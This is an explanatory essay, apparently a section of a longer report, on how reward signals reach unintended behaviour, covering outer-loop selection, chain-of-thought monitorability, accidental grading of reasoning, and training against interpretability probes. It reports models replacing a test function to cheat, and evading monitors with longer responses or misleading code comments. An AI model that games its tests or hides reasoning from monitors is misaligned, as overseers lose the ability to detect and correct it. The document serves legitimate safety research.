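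*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses the AlpacaFarm benchmark to examine how retraining affects gaming. Policies tended to exploit the reward model's peculiarities less over successive rounds, as the reward models came closer to the true preferences, though the performance gains diminished. Restarting each round from the original policy was robust but limited how far optimisation could go. Other ways of starting a round often failed to recover from early exploitation, so a better reward model doesn't reliably undo what a policy learned from a worse one. These results concern gaming of each round's reward model and leave open whether a policy can learn to influence the next one.

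Continuously retraining the reward model is riskier because corrupted rewards can enter its training data. Opryshko and colleagues froze their reward model for this reason. If it had kept training, it would have fitted the hacking bonus and learned to score hacking highly.

Their main method lets the reward model keep learning but controls which experience it learns from. When an observed reward differs noticeably from the model's prediction, the algorithm trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It then scores both policies with the current reward model and value estimates, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. If those scores are within $\varepsilon$ of the true return, the check rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than $2\varepsilon$ and accepts any that would raise it by more than $2\varepsilon$.

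The method performed about as well as training on the true reward in all seven tasks, though in one of them the researchers supplied a model of the world that the hack couldn't fool. Comparing the agent before and after a single training step didn't reliably prevent hacking, because by the time one step changed the policy, the value estimates and the reward model already favoured the new behaviour. The copies therefore need many training steps, 5,000 by default in the gridworlds. On the simulated robots, where the researchers timed it, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual.

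The check also depends on early data that contain no hacking. In a box-moving task, every run avoided the hack after 300 training steps on such data, but without any such steps the method did no better than ordinary training.

The agent judges its future policy with its present values, so it acts much like the TI-considering agent that avoided the user. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly calibrated evaluator can entrench bad preferences. If the early data had taught the agent to value rocks, experience that taught it to prefer diamonds would lower its score, and the check would discard the correction as a hack.

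## Checking for credit that arrives by an unintended route

An update without the data term gives a learner no credit for influencing its data, and a reward model frozen for one round gives a policy no credit for shaping the next reward model. Both protections depend on the rest of the training process. Selecting the best of several learners can restore the missing credit, and so can a bug that sends the wrong text to a grader. When two outputs share weights, training that changes one can also change the other, even without any credit for doing so.

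### A game against one's past self

Krueger and colleagues built small environments, which they call unit tests, to check whether a learning algorithm reveals an incentive that its designer meant to hide. One test adapts the prisoner's dilemma so that the agent cooperates or defects at each step, and its reward depends on that choice and its previous one.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
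|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting adds 1/2 to the reward at the current step and subtracts 1 from the reward at the next, so an agent that always defects gets −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0, so each action gets credit only for the reward at the same step. They want the agent to defect, because an agent that ignores later rewards has no reason to change its environment to raise them. An agent that mostly cooperates fails the test.

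Agents trained with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, almost always passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, the outer loop also used in the recommender simulation. Here it ranked the agents at regular intervals, replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusted the learning rates. Each agent's update still used $\gamma = 0$, and the ranking used only the reward at the last step of each interval. Even so, large populations often learned to cooperate, especially when the intervals were short.

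A short calculation explains why the ranking matters. If an agent cooperates with probability $c$ at every step, its average reward is

$$c - \tfrac{1}{2}c - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}(c - 1)$$

The $c$ term comes from having cooperated at the previous step, and the $-\tfrac{1}{2}c$ term from cooperating now. The agent's own update treats the previous action as fixed, so it responds only to the $-\tfrac{1}{2}c$ and pushes $c$ down. The ranking uses the whole reward, which rises with $c$. An agent that cooperates 90 per cent of the time averages −0.05 and one that cooperates 10 per cent of the time averages −0.45, so the outer loop replaces the defector with a copy of the cooperator. The outer loop therefore selects for the agent's influence on its own future, which the short-sighted update leaves out.

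Population-based training produced cooperation even when it ranked the agents at every step, which gave an agent no time to benefit from its own cooperation before being ranked. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the ranking also exploits a correlation, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too.

In an example based on theirs, five agents all cooperate and get 0. One switches to defecting, gets 1/2, and is copied over another agent. At the next step the new copy gets 1/2, but the original defector gets −1/2 because it defected earlier. From then on both defectors score below the cooperators, and if the outer loop keeps replacing the lowest scorer with a copy of the highest, all five agents cooperate again after five steps.

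To separate the two explanations, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer REINFORCE loop that maximised the total reward over the last few steps. Cooperation then appeared only when that total covered more than one step, so a longer horizon alone is enough to reveal the incentive.

Their prediction problem has a similar trade-off, because a bad guess can make a later target easier to predict. The learner predicts two random numbers that average zero. Guessing just above 0.5 for one of them adds 0.25 to the expected squared error, but it removes all the randomness from the other number at the next step.

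### Q-learning without an outer loop

The correlation can reveal the incentive even without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested a Q-learning agent with $\gamma = 0$. The agent estimated each action's value as the average reward that had come with it, and took the action with the higher estimate except for a 10 per cent chance of choosing at random.

If the previous action were equally likely to be cooperating or defecting, the average reward would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the agent would learn to defect. But when an agent keeps repeating an action, most of those steps follow the same action. Its estimate for defecting then comes mainly from steps that followed a defection, where the reward is −1/2, and its estimate for cooperating comes mainly from steps that followed cooperation, where the reward is 0. When defecting starts to look better, the agent switches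 to it and gets 1/2 once, then −1/2 repeatedly, until its estimate for defecting drops and cooperating looks better again.

In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time, with its estimates for cooperating and defecting both near −0.07. In the other runs, it settled on defecting, with estimates of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. Cooperation still persisted in runs of 50,000 steps instead of 3,000.

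To produce this failure, the researchers gave the agent one invented memory of a bad result from defecting and made its first step follow a cooperation. Without that kind of start, it always learned to defect. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often Q-learning would fail in practice, but it shows that setting the discount factor to zero doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent.

### Moving learners between environments

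Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, trains several learners in as many copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. A learner that cooperates leaves the benefit to whichever learner comes next. If the previous occupant cooperated with probability $c'$, the newcomer's average reward is

$$c' - \tfrac{1}{2}c - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

so its own cooperation can only lower its score. The ranking then favours defectors, just as each agent's own update does. When there are more learners than steps in an interval, no learner returns to the same copy before the next ranking.

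Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten ranked at every step, which still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. With Q-learning, context swapping prevented majority cooperation in every run.

It also needs copies of the environment that stay similar and don't affect one another. That may be why it failed to stop the drift in the recommender simulation, where each copy's users changed differently and a recommender suited to one copy could be wrong for the next. A company with one real population of users has no copies to swap between.

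### Choosing checkpoints and settings

Population-based training is uncommon, but developers routinely save checkpoints (versions of a network from different points in training) and keep the one that scores best. They also compare finished runs to choose hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate or the weight on an auxiliary loss). If the score includes the auxiliary signal, this selection could reward influence even if no individual update did. This is an inference from Krueger and colleagues' results, and their experiments did not test it.

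In the two-room example, an auxiliary loss on a shared trunk left one agent with a 47.5 per cent chance of choosing B and another with a 52.5 per cent chance. Their prediction heads are equally good, but their average errors on their own episodes are 0.500 and 0.518 respectively. A designer who keeps the agent with the lower error therefore chooses the one that drifted towards the predictable room. The designer can avoid this by scoring both agents on the same records, half from each room. Both then score 0.509, so the drift no longer affects the choice.

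Selection has a larger effect when it is repeated. Suppose ten runs differ by chance in their probability of choosing B, with a mean of 50 per cent and a standard deviation of 5 points. Keeping the run with the lowest error on its own episodes gives an agent that chooses B about 42 per cent of the time. If each new set of runs starts from the last winner and varies as much as before, five rounds reduce this to about 12 per cent. Krueger and colleagues note that population-based training has more control than most outer loops because it copies the networks' parameters many times during a run. A hyperparameter search can only favour settings that make the drift away from B more likely.

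*ai mistake seeding*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical example with language models. In it, a grader scores a corrected answer above one that was right from the start. If training credits only the last response, a model may learn to correct its mistakes but gets no credit for having made them. But an outer loop that compared whole training runs could favour models that make mistakes they can later correct.

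Developers can act as an outer loop. In its April 2026 risk update on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic warns that frequently adjusting training in response to an evaluation can overfit to that evaluation, much as training on it directly would. The risk grows with the number of things the developers can adjust.

### How a score on the answer reaches the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes monitors that read this text and flag signs of harmful intent. These monitors are useful partly because the reasoning may contain information that training rewards the model for keeping out of its answers. To keep the reasoning informative, OpenAI proposed in 2025 to train only against monitors that see the output and not the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain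 of Thought*, an ICLR 2026 paper, finds that such training can still make the reasoning less informative.

It identifies two mechanisms. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may generalise and make its reasoning look safe too. And because the answer comes after the reasoning, safe-looking reasoning may make a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both.

The second mechanism follows directly from the policy gradient. If the model writes reasoning $z$ and then answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and a grader gives the answer alone a score $S(y)$, the gradient of the average score is

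$$\mathbb{E}\big[S(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x) + S(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\big]$$

The grader never reads $z$, but the update still makes reasoning more likely when good scores follow it.

Suppose a customer-service model loses 1 point whenever its reply names a competitor. Half of its reasoning texts mention the competitor. The reply names the competitor 40 per cent of the time when the reasoning mentions it and 10 per cent of the time when the reasoning does not. If a single parameter controls whether the reasoning mentions the competitor, the penalty contributes a gradient of $0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.075$ against that mention, even though the company may have wanted to change only the reply.

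For the task reward, this credit is desirable, because it is how reinforcement learning teaches a model to reason usefully. The formula suggests treating a penalty on the answer's appearance differently, by applying the task reward $R$ to every token and the penalty $P$ only to the answer:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x) + (R-P)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\big]$$

In the example, the 0.075 disappears, but the model no longer learns to reason in ways that help it avoid the penalty.

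This change doesn't stop the generalisation, because the same weights still produce the reasoning and the answer. An update to the answer can shift the reasoning, just as an auxiliary loss on a shared trunk shifts the policy. This shift is a side effect, so there is no credit to remove, and preventing it would require separate parameters for the reasoning and the answer. The ICLR paper introduces two mitigations of its own for these problems and reports that they achieve a Pareto improvement over regular training in monitorability and task performance, meaning that improving one did not worsen the other.

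Credit can also travel backwards through a model's internal layers during ordinary training on fixed text. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that the calculations at each position can use results from earlier positions, even though next-token prediction looks like a short-sighted objective. The gradient of a later prediction error therefore also trains the earlier calculations. In the two-part gradient, this effect belongs to the loss term because the text stays fixed and the path is differentiable.

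### When the grader sees the reasoning by mistake

Hiding the reasoning from a grader also depends on the code working as intended. Anthropic reports that a technical error let reward code read the chain of thought in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. The code sometimes included preference models, which are trained to score responses. The error was confined to computer use through a graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

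Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it's plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. When researchers replaced the model's reasoning on math problems with a paraphrase, it solved them just as well, which suggests that it wasn't relying on meanings hidden in the wording. That result is little evidence about office work or computer use, where much of the exposure to the error occurred.

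Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) describes two further cases. In the first, reported in the Opus 4.6 system card, a separate error exposed less than 0.01 per cent of samples, concentrated near the end of training. In the second, reported in a risk report on the earlier Claude Opus 4, the model's reasoning was exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to avoid training on it.

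A stated policy is weak evidence that a company has avoided such errors. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) revised its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to say that it had continued not to train on the model's chain of thought. The company's later account of Mythos Preview doesn't list Opus 4.5 among the models affected by the 8 per cent error. But the models that followed were affected even though Anthropic meant to keep reasoning away from the reward. The April figures may also be incomplete. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator thezvi (2026), devotes a section to reasoning exposed to grading in the company's August 2026 report.

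Redwood Research speculates that many groups were building training environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It estimates that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours, and that building a process to catch most such errors before training would have taken a couple of weeks.

Inspecting the exact inputs to the reward code for 100 random episodes would probably have caught the larger error. If 8 per cent of episodes are affected, the chance that a sample of 100 contains none is about 1 in 4,000. If an error affects only 0.01 per cent of episodes, the same sample has a 1 per cent chance of including an affected one, and reaching a 95 per cent chance would take checking about 30,000. Redwood Research therefore suggests concentrating some checks on influential stages, such as the end of training.

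Redwood Research doesn't think these incidents are the main reason Anthropic's models put less of their thinking into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do. It suspects spillover from training on outputs, partly because Anthropic's models sometimes think in the output itself. It also notes that Anthropic's safety claims didn't rely much on reading the model's reasoning, which limits the immediate damage.

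### What OpenAI's investigation could detect

The same post praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its models' reasoning out of training, but OpenAI later found that it had made a similar mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that language-model graders had access to the reasoning during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of the trajectories. OpenAI discovered this by running a system it had built to detect such access on past training.

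OpenAI concluded that the effect on monitorability was probably small. Letting graders see the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the rewards they gave, and a score for how well monitors can use the reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected stages. OpenAI also reran training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the score was unaffected, but it didn't rerun training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

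Redwood Research mostly agrees, and says the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. Its remaining doubt is about small effects. Two graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree in perhaps 3 per cent of cases because their prompts differ slightly. Comparing graders with and without access to the reasoning would then be too coarse to detect a 1 per cent effect.

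Even a very small effect could matter in a large run. Redwood Research estimates that if the standard deviation in reward due to the reasoning is 1/10,000 of that due to everything else combined, training on $N$ trajectories changes the reasoning about as much as training on $N/10{,}000$ trajectories where the reasoning determines the entire reward. In a frontier model's training, $N/10{,}000$ could still be more trajectories than most published research on the subject uses.

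OpenAI also ran experiments on how much of this training it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models, and the properties they measured didn't change. Redwood Research finds this compelling for those properties, but thinks others may change at different speeds. The measurements might also miss it if a model stopped making a rare but important kind of statement. Redwood puts the chance that the training suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or something similarly concerning at around 3 per cent.

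### Testing a training run

A designer can begin by checking which inputs the reward code receives. Redwood Research suggests taking random trajectories, changing only the reasoning, and seeing whether the reward changes by more than the grader's usual randomness. The same test works for any signal. In the two-room example, the designer can take a recorded episode and raise its prediction error by 0.1 without changing the room or the task reward. If the error is meant to be used only as a loss, the agent's reward should stay the same. If the reward falls by 0.1, the error is also acting as a penalty of weight 1.

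The next step is to log both parts of the gradient. For $n$ recorded episodes $z_i$, they are

$$g_{\text{loss}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \nabla L(z_i,\theta), \qquad g_{\text{data}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(L(z_i,\theta)-b\big)\nabla\log p_\theta(z_i)$$

where $b$ is the average signal, subtracted to reduce noise. The designer should log $g_{\text{data}}$ even if training isn't supposed to use it, because it shows how strongly the agent could lower the signal by changing its behaviour. To find out whether the update really leaves it out, the designer can compute the update twice on the same episodes, with and without the auxiliary signal, and compare the difference with the two logged terms.

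In the two-room example, the data term was 0.092 at even odds with a trained head. Estimating it from a batch of 100 episodes gives a standard error of about 0.023, which is small enough to distinguish the term from 0.

A small data term can do harm if the agent hasn't yet found any task reward, because nothing opposes the penalty. With a penalty of weight 0.01, the data term contributes only about 0.0009, which the task reward would easily outweigh. Without that reward, 10,000 updates with a step size of 0.1 reduce the agent's chance of choosing B from 50 to about 30 per cent. The designer should therefore compare the data term with the task gradient throughout training, and consider how many updates it can accumulate over.

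Gradient logs can't show an outer loop, because selection happens between updates. To detect one, the designer has to rerun training with parts of the process switched off. The table gives the expected results for the two rooms with a penalty of weight 1, assuming that the head starts by reporting 0.5 in both rooms and that the agent explores enough for the head to learn about both.

| Error trains the head | Error penalised in the reward | Room learned | Error on the agent's own episodes | Error on a fixed set, half from each room | Task reward |
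|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | B | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.0 |
| Yes | No | B | 0.693 | 0.509 | 1.0 |
| No | Yes | B | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.0 |
| Yes | Yes | A | 0.325 | 0.509 | 0.8 |

With an untrained head, the penalty favours neither room, so a designer who tested the penalty on its own would have approved it. When the head is also learning, adding the penalty lowers the error on the agent's own episodes but leaves the error on the fixed set at 0.509, which shows that the agent is gaming the penalty.

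Removing a reward also changes the noise and scale of the updates, which can alter behaviour for unrelated reasons. To control for this, the designer can keep the penalty but shuffle its values among the episodes in each batch. The penalties are then the same size but no longer depend on which room the agent chose, so it should learn to prefer B. Krueger and colleagues used a different control, varying their game so that cooperating did not reduce the immediate reward, or even increased it. This helped them distinguish a real bias towards later reward from chance. In the two-room example, the designer could make both lights equally unpredictable, so that any remaining preference for A must have another cause.

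To test for selection effects, the designer can repeat the process with winners chosen at random. The test needs several runs because these failures don't happen every time. If one run in three fails, as in the Q-learning experiment, five runs would all pass 13 per cent of the time, and ten would all pass about 2 per cent of the time.

The fixed set of records is useful only while it plays no part in training or selection. If the designer uses it to choose the weight on the loss, the designer needs a different measure, such as how quickly the agent learns a new task from the same features. Anthropic describes a similar division. When its broad monitoring or auditing reveals a problem, researchers build a simple evaluation that reproduces it and use that evaluation to develop a solution. The training data for the solution come from a third source, and Anthropic doesn't train directly against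 the original monitoring or audits.

The designer should also plant a leak to find out how small a leak the tests can detect. Anthropic did something similar when it gave its training monitor a set of known reward hacks. The monitor caught about 90 per cent of them often enough to treat them as a severe issue. In the two rooms, a planted penalty of weight 0.1 still leaves B ahead by 0.163, so the agent ends up choosing B in every rerun and comparing final behaviour misses the leak. The gradient log would show the leak from the first hundred or so episodes after the head has learned how the lights behave.

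## Using signals read from the model's own activations

In the two-room example, prediction error was safer as a loss than as a reward. The reverse can be true when the signal comes from a probe that reads a model's internal activations. A designer who wants a language model to stop cheating at programming problems might train a probe to detect cheating, then train the model to keep the probe's score low. If the score is used as a loss, training can lower it without stopping the cheating.

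Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, accepts that there is no sharp line between a model with a probe attached and a model with an auxiliary output head. But their purposes differ, because a probe is useful only while its score tracks the behaviour it was trained to detect.

### Four ways to train on a probe

Let $h_\theta(y)$ be the activations at one layer when a model with parameters $\theta$ processes its own response $y$. A simple linear probe computes

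$$s_\theta(y) = w\cdot h_\theta(y)$$

where $w$ is the direction in activation space that the probe reads. A high score indicates cheating.

The most direct design adds the probe's score to the loss and differentiates through the probe, which contributes $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta s_\theta(y)]$ to the update. This is the loss term, so the score on a given response can fall only if the activations change. The derivative of the score with respect to $h$ is $w$, so the gradient at that layer points along the direction the probe measures. The model may also write fewer cheating responses, but only as a side effect.

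Suppose a model's tendency to cheat depends on the sum of 100 activations, each equal to 1, and the probe reads one of them. Pushing that activation to 0 reduces the probe's reading to 0 but lowers the sum by only 1 per cent.

A designer can instead subtract the probe's score from the reward without differentiating through it. A language model's activations depend on its parameters and the text it has processed, so within one update, two responses to the same prompt get different scores only because their text differs. The update makes the lower-scoring text more likely, whether that text is honest code or a cheat worded so that the probe misses it. The update does not reward encoding the same text differently, although the encoding can still drift as training changes the shared layers.

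Using a frozen copy of the model removes the effect of this drift. The model in training writes the response, the copy processes the text, and the probe reads the copy's activations. The score is then a fixed function of the text, like the score from an ordinary frozen reward model. But the probe no longer reads the model in training, so if that model develops a hidden reason for writing a harmless-looking response, the probe can't detect it.

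Byrnes describes a fourth design, based on his view of the human brain. He argues that the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. In his simplified version, desires are a linear function of beliefs, so the value of a plan $p$ is

$$V(p) = \phi\cdot b_\psi(p)$$

where $b_\psi(p)$ represents what the system believes about the plan. Errors in predicting the world train $\psi$, while reward trains only $\phi$. A probe can read the beliefs and affect the reward, but that reward doesn't directly change the beliefs. Byrnes's example is compassion. People can feel bad because they believe a distant friend is suffering, which suggests that the brain's reward depends on the content of a learned model of the world.

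| Design | What the update credits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the loss | Changing the activations for given text | The probe goes silent while cheating continues |
| Score as a reward, from the model in training | Writing text that scores well | Misleading text, or drift in the activations |
| Score as a reward, from a frozen copy | Writing text that scores well | Misleading text, or motives the copy can't infer |
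| Reward that updates values but not beliefs | Favouring plans that score well | Plans that the probe misjudges |

Language models don't have an obvious boundary between beliefs and desires. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested gradient routing, which restricts the parameters that a particular training signal can change. The commenter added that it isn't clear whether separate parameters for desires exist, or how to create them without making the model less capable.

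### What an accurate probe reinforces

A contributor to the forum LessWrong argued in March 2026 that using a probe's score as a reward is much safer than differentiating through the probe. Reinforcement learning selects among behaviours the model already shows. Suppose a model writes 32 responses and the probe flags 16 of them as cheating. If the probe is accurate, nearly all of the other 16 are honest, so training mostly reinforces honest behaviour.

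Suppose 99 per cent of the variation in the score comes from whether the model cheats, and 1 per cent comes from quirks that make the probe fail. If both are about equally easy to learn, training should reduce cheating much faster than it teaches the model to exploit the quirks. A gradient through the probe, however, doesn't depend on what the model has already tried, so it can move the activations away from the one direction the probe reads. That is much easier than changing all the circuits involved in cheating.

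The contributor acknowledges that this reasoning probably fails against a superintelligent model that is working out how to subvert the probe, but thinks subverting it would be very hard. Similarly, a person would struggle to fool a brain-scanning lie detector that was right 99.9 per cent of the time and responded even to lies the person barely noticed telling.

A much less capable model can get past a probe if the cheating it misses pays well enough. Suppose half of a model's responses cheat, and the probe flags 95 per cent of these and no honest ones. Cheating earns 1, and the penalty cancels this reward when the probe flags the response. The problems are hard, so an honest response earns 0.2 on average. If the model has a separate parameter for each kind of response and chooses among them with a softmax function, the policy gradient for kind $i$ is

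$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $p_i$ is its probability, $r_i$ its average reward and $\bar r$ the average over all responses.

| | Honest | Flagged cheating | Missed cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Share at the start | 50% | 47.5% | 2.5% |
| Gradient at the start | 0.038 | −0.059 | 0.022 |
| Share once flagged cheating has gone | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| Gradient at that point | −0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |

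At first, the reward reinforces honest responses most strongly, as predicted in the March argument. Once the flagged cheating has disappeared, the same reward trains the model to replace honest responses with cheating that the probe misses. A larger penalty wouldn't help, because it never applies to the cheating that the probe misses.

The outcome changes if the probe's misses are random and the model can't learn to produce them. All cheating then gets an average reward of 0.05, which is less than an honest response gets, so training eliminates it. The probe's initial accuracy is the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on whether its errors follow a pattern that the model can learn.

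### Goodfire's experiment with hallucinations

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with rewards from probes on a frozen copy of the model. They call the method reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR). They all work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, so the company is reporting results on its own method.

The task was to reduce hallucinations, or false factual claims, in long answers by Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. The prompts came from a set of about 20,000 questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. One probe located factual claims in each answer, and another estimated whether each claim was false. The researchers trained these probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, another Google model, which checked the claims with web search.

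When the second probe flagged a claim, the model received a separate prompt to keep, retract or correct it. Two separate reward probes, which read the frozen copy's activations, scored the response, one for retractions and the other for corrections. The final reward was the probe's score multiplied by the original model's ratings for legibility and staying on topic.

Training lasted 360 steps. Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about \$3,800, compared with about \$344,000 if Gemini had checked every response.

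The full system reduced hallucinations by 58 per cent. Only 10 percentage points of that came from the trained model making fewer false claims in its ordinary answers. The rest came from inserting corrections and retractions into the answers. These fixed or withdrew false claims directly, which accounted for 13 points, and made later claims more accurate, which accounted for 35. The result also depended on generating 32 candidate responses for each flagged claim and using the probes to help choose among them.

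Much of the benefit didn't require reinforcement learning. The original model achieved a reduction of about 31 per cent when it had the same monitoring and its corrections were inserted into the answers. The trained model achieved a similar reduction when its corrections were kept out of the answers. The headline figure therefore measures the whole system for detecting and correcting errors. The 10-point reduction is the clearest sign that training changed the model's ordinary behaviour.

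The improvement didn't come from making fewer claims. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original. Its scores changed by no more than a point on nine of ten standard benchmarks and fell by two points on the tenth, a general-knowledge test called MMLU.

Prasad and colleagues also checked, on a single training run, whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model. Using the trained model's activations to choose among 32 responses gave essentially the same rates of successful corrections and retractions as using the frozen copy's. The monitoring probes also remained useful on the trained model. When corrections were inserted into the answers, 85 per cent of the probes' flags were correct, but they caught only 56 per cent of the hallucinations.

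Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a web article about the paper, interprets these results as evidence that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations. But the reward probes read the frozen copy, so training never rewarded the model for changing the activations they read, and it didn't use the monitoring probes' scores as rewards. The results therefore suggest only that representations drifted little as a side effect over 360 steps. They don't show how well a probe would keep working if training differentiated through it. Goodfire calls the result only a first data point.

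The model could also have learned to write corrections that the frozen probes scored highly whether or not they were right. In one example, a failed correction received a reward of 0.785. The evaluation used Gemini to judge the final answers, which would catch many such errors, but not those the probes had learned from Gemini's own labels.

According to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, Goodfire later repeated its own experiment on Silico, its training platform, which it announced as a private beta in July 2026.

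### Penalties and screening in a coding task

*Steering RL Training*, a 2025 benchmark project advised by Neel Nanda and Josh Engels, tested probes alongside other ways to detect cheating. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to solve programming problems. A `run_tests()` function checked the model's code, but the model could replace that function with its own version. The prompt included the function's name but no mention that it could be replaced.

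Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat 0.09 per cent of the time. After 200 training steps with no intervention, it cheated on 79 per cent of the evaluation problems. In another 14 per cent it gave a correct answer but replaced the test function anyway.

The researchers compared two ways to use a monitor. With a penalty, they subtracted 3 from a flagged response's reward, which cancelled the reward for passing the tests. With screening, they removed flagged responses from the update. They trained the probe on the original model's activations and didn't differentiate through it during reinforcement learning. They did three training runs for each combination of monitor and intervention.

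| Monitor | With a penalty | With screening |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | About 0% cheating | 0.9% cheating |
| Probe | 0% cheating | One of three runs learned to cheat |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge | Some protection against cheating | Two of three runs learned to cheat |

A penalty based on the probe worked better than one based on a monitor that was more accurate overall. The probe was right 80 per cent of the time during training, and the model did not learn to cheat in any of the three runs that used it for the penalty. With an artificial monitor that was right 90 per cent of the time, the model learned to cheat in one run, and the average rate of cheating was 15 per cent.

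The researchers suggest that the probe may have detected early signs of cheating. A simpler difference between the monitors is the kind of errors they made. Each run produced about 51,000 responses, and no run with the probe penalty contained more than three successful cheats, so almost all of the probe's errors must have been false alarms. The artificial monitor missed about 10 per cent of cheats.

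Missed cheats mattered because of the size of the penalty. A response in the right format earned 0.5 even if the code was wrong, while a successful cheat earned 3.5 before any penalty. If the monitor misses a fraction $m$ of cheats, the average reward for cheating is

$$3.5 - 3(1-m) = 0.5 + 3m$$

On problems the model can't solve, cheating therefore earns more reward than failing whenever $m$ is above zero. At a miss rate of 10 per cent, cheating earns 0.8. The researchers calculate that a penalty of 4 would reduce this to −0.10, but it would also increase the punishment for honest responses that the monitor flags by mistake.

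At the same monitor accuracy, screening damaged coding performance less than penalties did, with a solve rate about 2.3 percentage points higher. But screening gives the model no reason to avoid cheating. Even when the monitor was always correct, training reinforced responses that gave a correct answer and also replaced the test function, so the model replaced it more often. If a monitor raises many false alarms, screening removes more of the batch, and the few cheating responses that remain have more influence on the update.

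Across all the monitors, cheating rose above 20 per cent in four screening runs and one penalty run. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over training. The researchers caution that there were too few runs to tell whether the model was evading the monitors. Accuracy can also fall without evasion if cheats become more common and the monitor is worse at recognising them than honest responses.

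They did find some changes in the text that might have misled the monitors. In one run with the language-model judge, responses became much longer, and the judge was less accurate on long responses. In a screening run with the probe, the model added more comments to its code, including some that described the code inaccurately. A model can learn either change without altering how it represents a given response, so using a frozen copy wouldn't prevent this kind of gaming.

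### The case for never training on a probe

*The Most Forbidden Technique* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2025) argues that developers should train on a model's final output, but never on the results from the tools they use to inspect how the model produced it. Developers use those tools to detect misbehavior, and training against them can teach the model to hide the evidence, leaving developers less able to detect problems when they most need to.

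Eliezer Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He argued that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly makes the thoughts better and partly makes the bad ones harder to detect. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure may become unreliable once people use it as a target.

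Mowshowitz extends the warning to indirect uses. If developers fix only the flaws in a training environment that their monitor finds, they may push the model towards exploiting flaws the monitor can't find. He quotes a joke by the researcher Davidad in which Frog puts a model's reasoning inside a stop-gradient box to keep optimisation pressure off it, and Toad replies that there is still selection pressure. The same applies to probes, because selection pressure can still come through the policy gradient and the developers' own choices when a stop-gradient is in place.

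The evidence in Mowshowitz's article comes mainly from an OpenAI experiment on written reasoning. It doesn't show how easily a model can learn to evade a probe, particularly a probe on a frozen copy of the model. His argument for a complete ban also depends on how valuable the probe is as an independent check, so developers lose less by training on a probe they would never have trusted as one.

*Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a LessWrong post about Goodfire's research plans, discusses the company's proposal to split a gradient into components with understandable meanings, then choose which ones to apply. This differs from penalising activations that a probe flags, but the post leaves open whether the difference is enough to keep the model from learning to game the signal.

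### Byrnes's exception and his correction

Like Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz, Byrnes opposes straightforward training of language models on interpretability signals. He thinks it is almost certainly a very bad idea unless interpretability becomes good enough to detect every problematic thought, which he considers unlikely. He makes an exception for the design in which reward updates desires but not beliefs. He originally wrote that this design creates no gradient that directly undermines the interpretability system.

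On 13 February 2026, he added in a footnote that this was too simple. A system might already have two plans for deceiving someone, only one of which the probe detects. If the system happens to use the undetected plan, a kind of policy gradient will make it more likely to use that plan again. Reward could also reinforce a plan that partly avoids detection, then gradually lead the system to one that avoids it completely.

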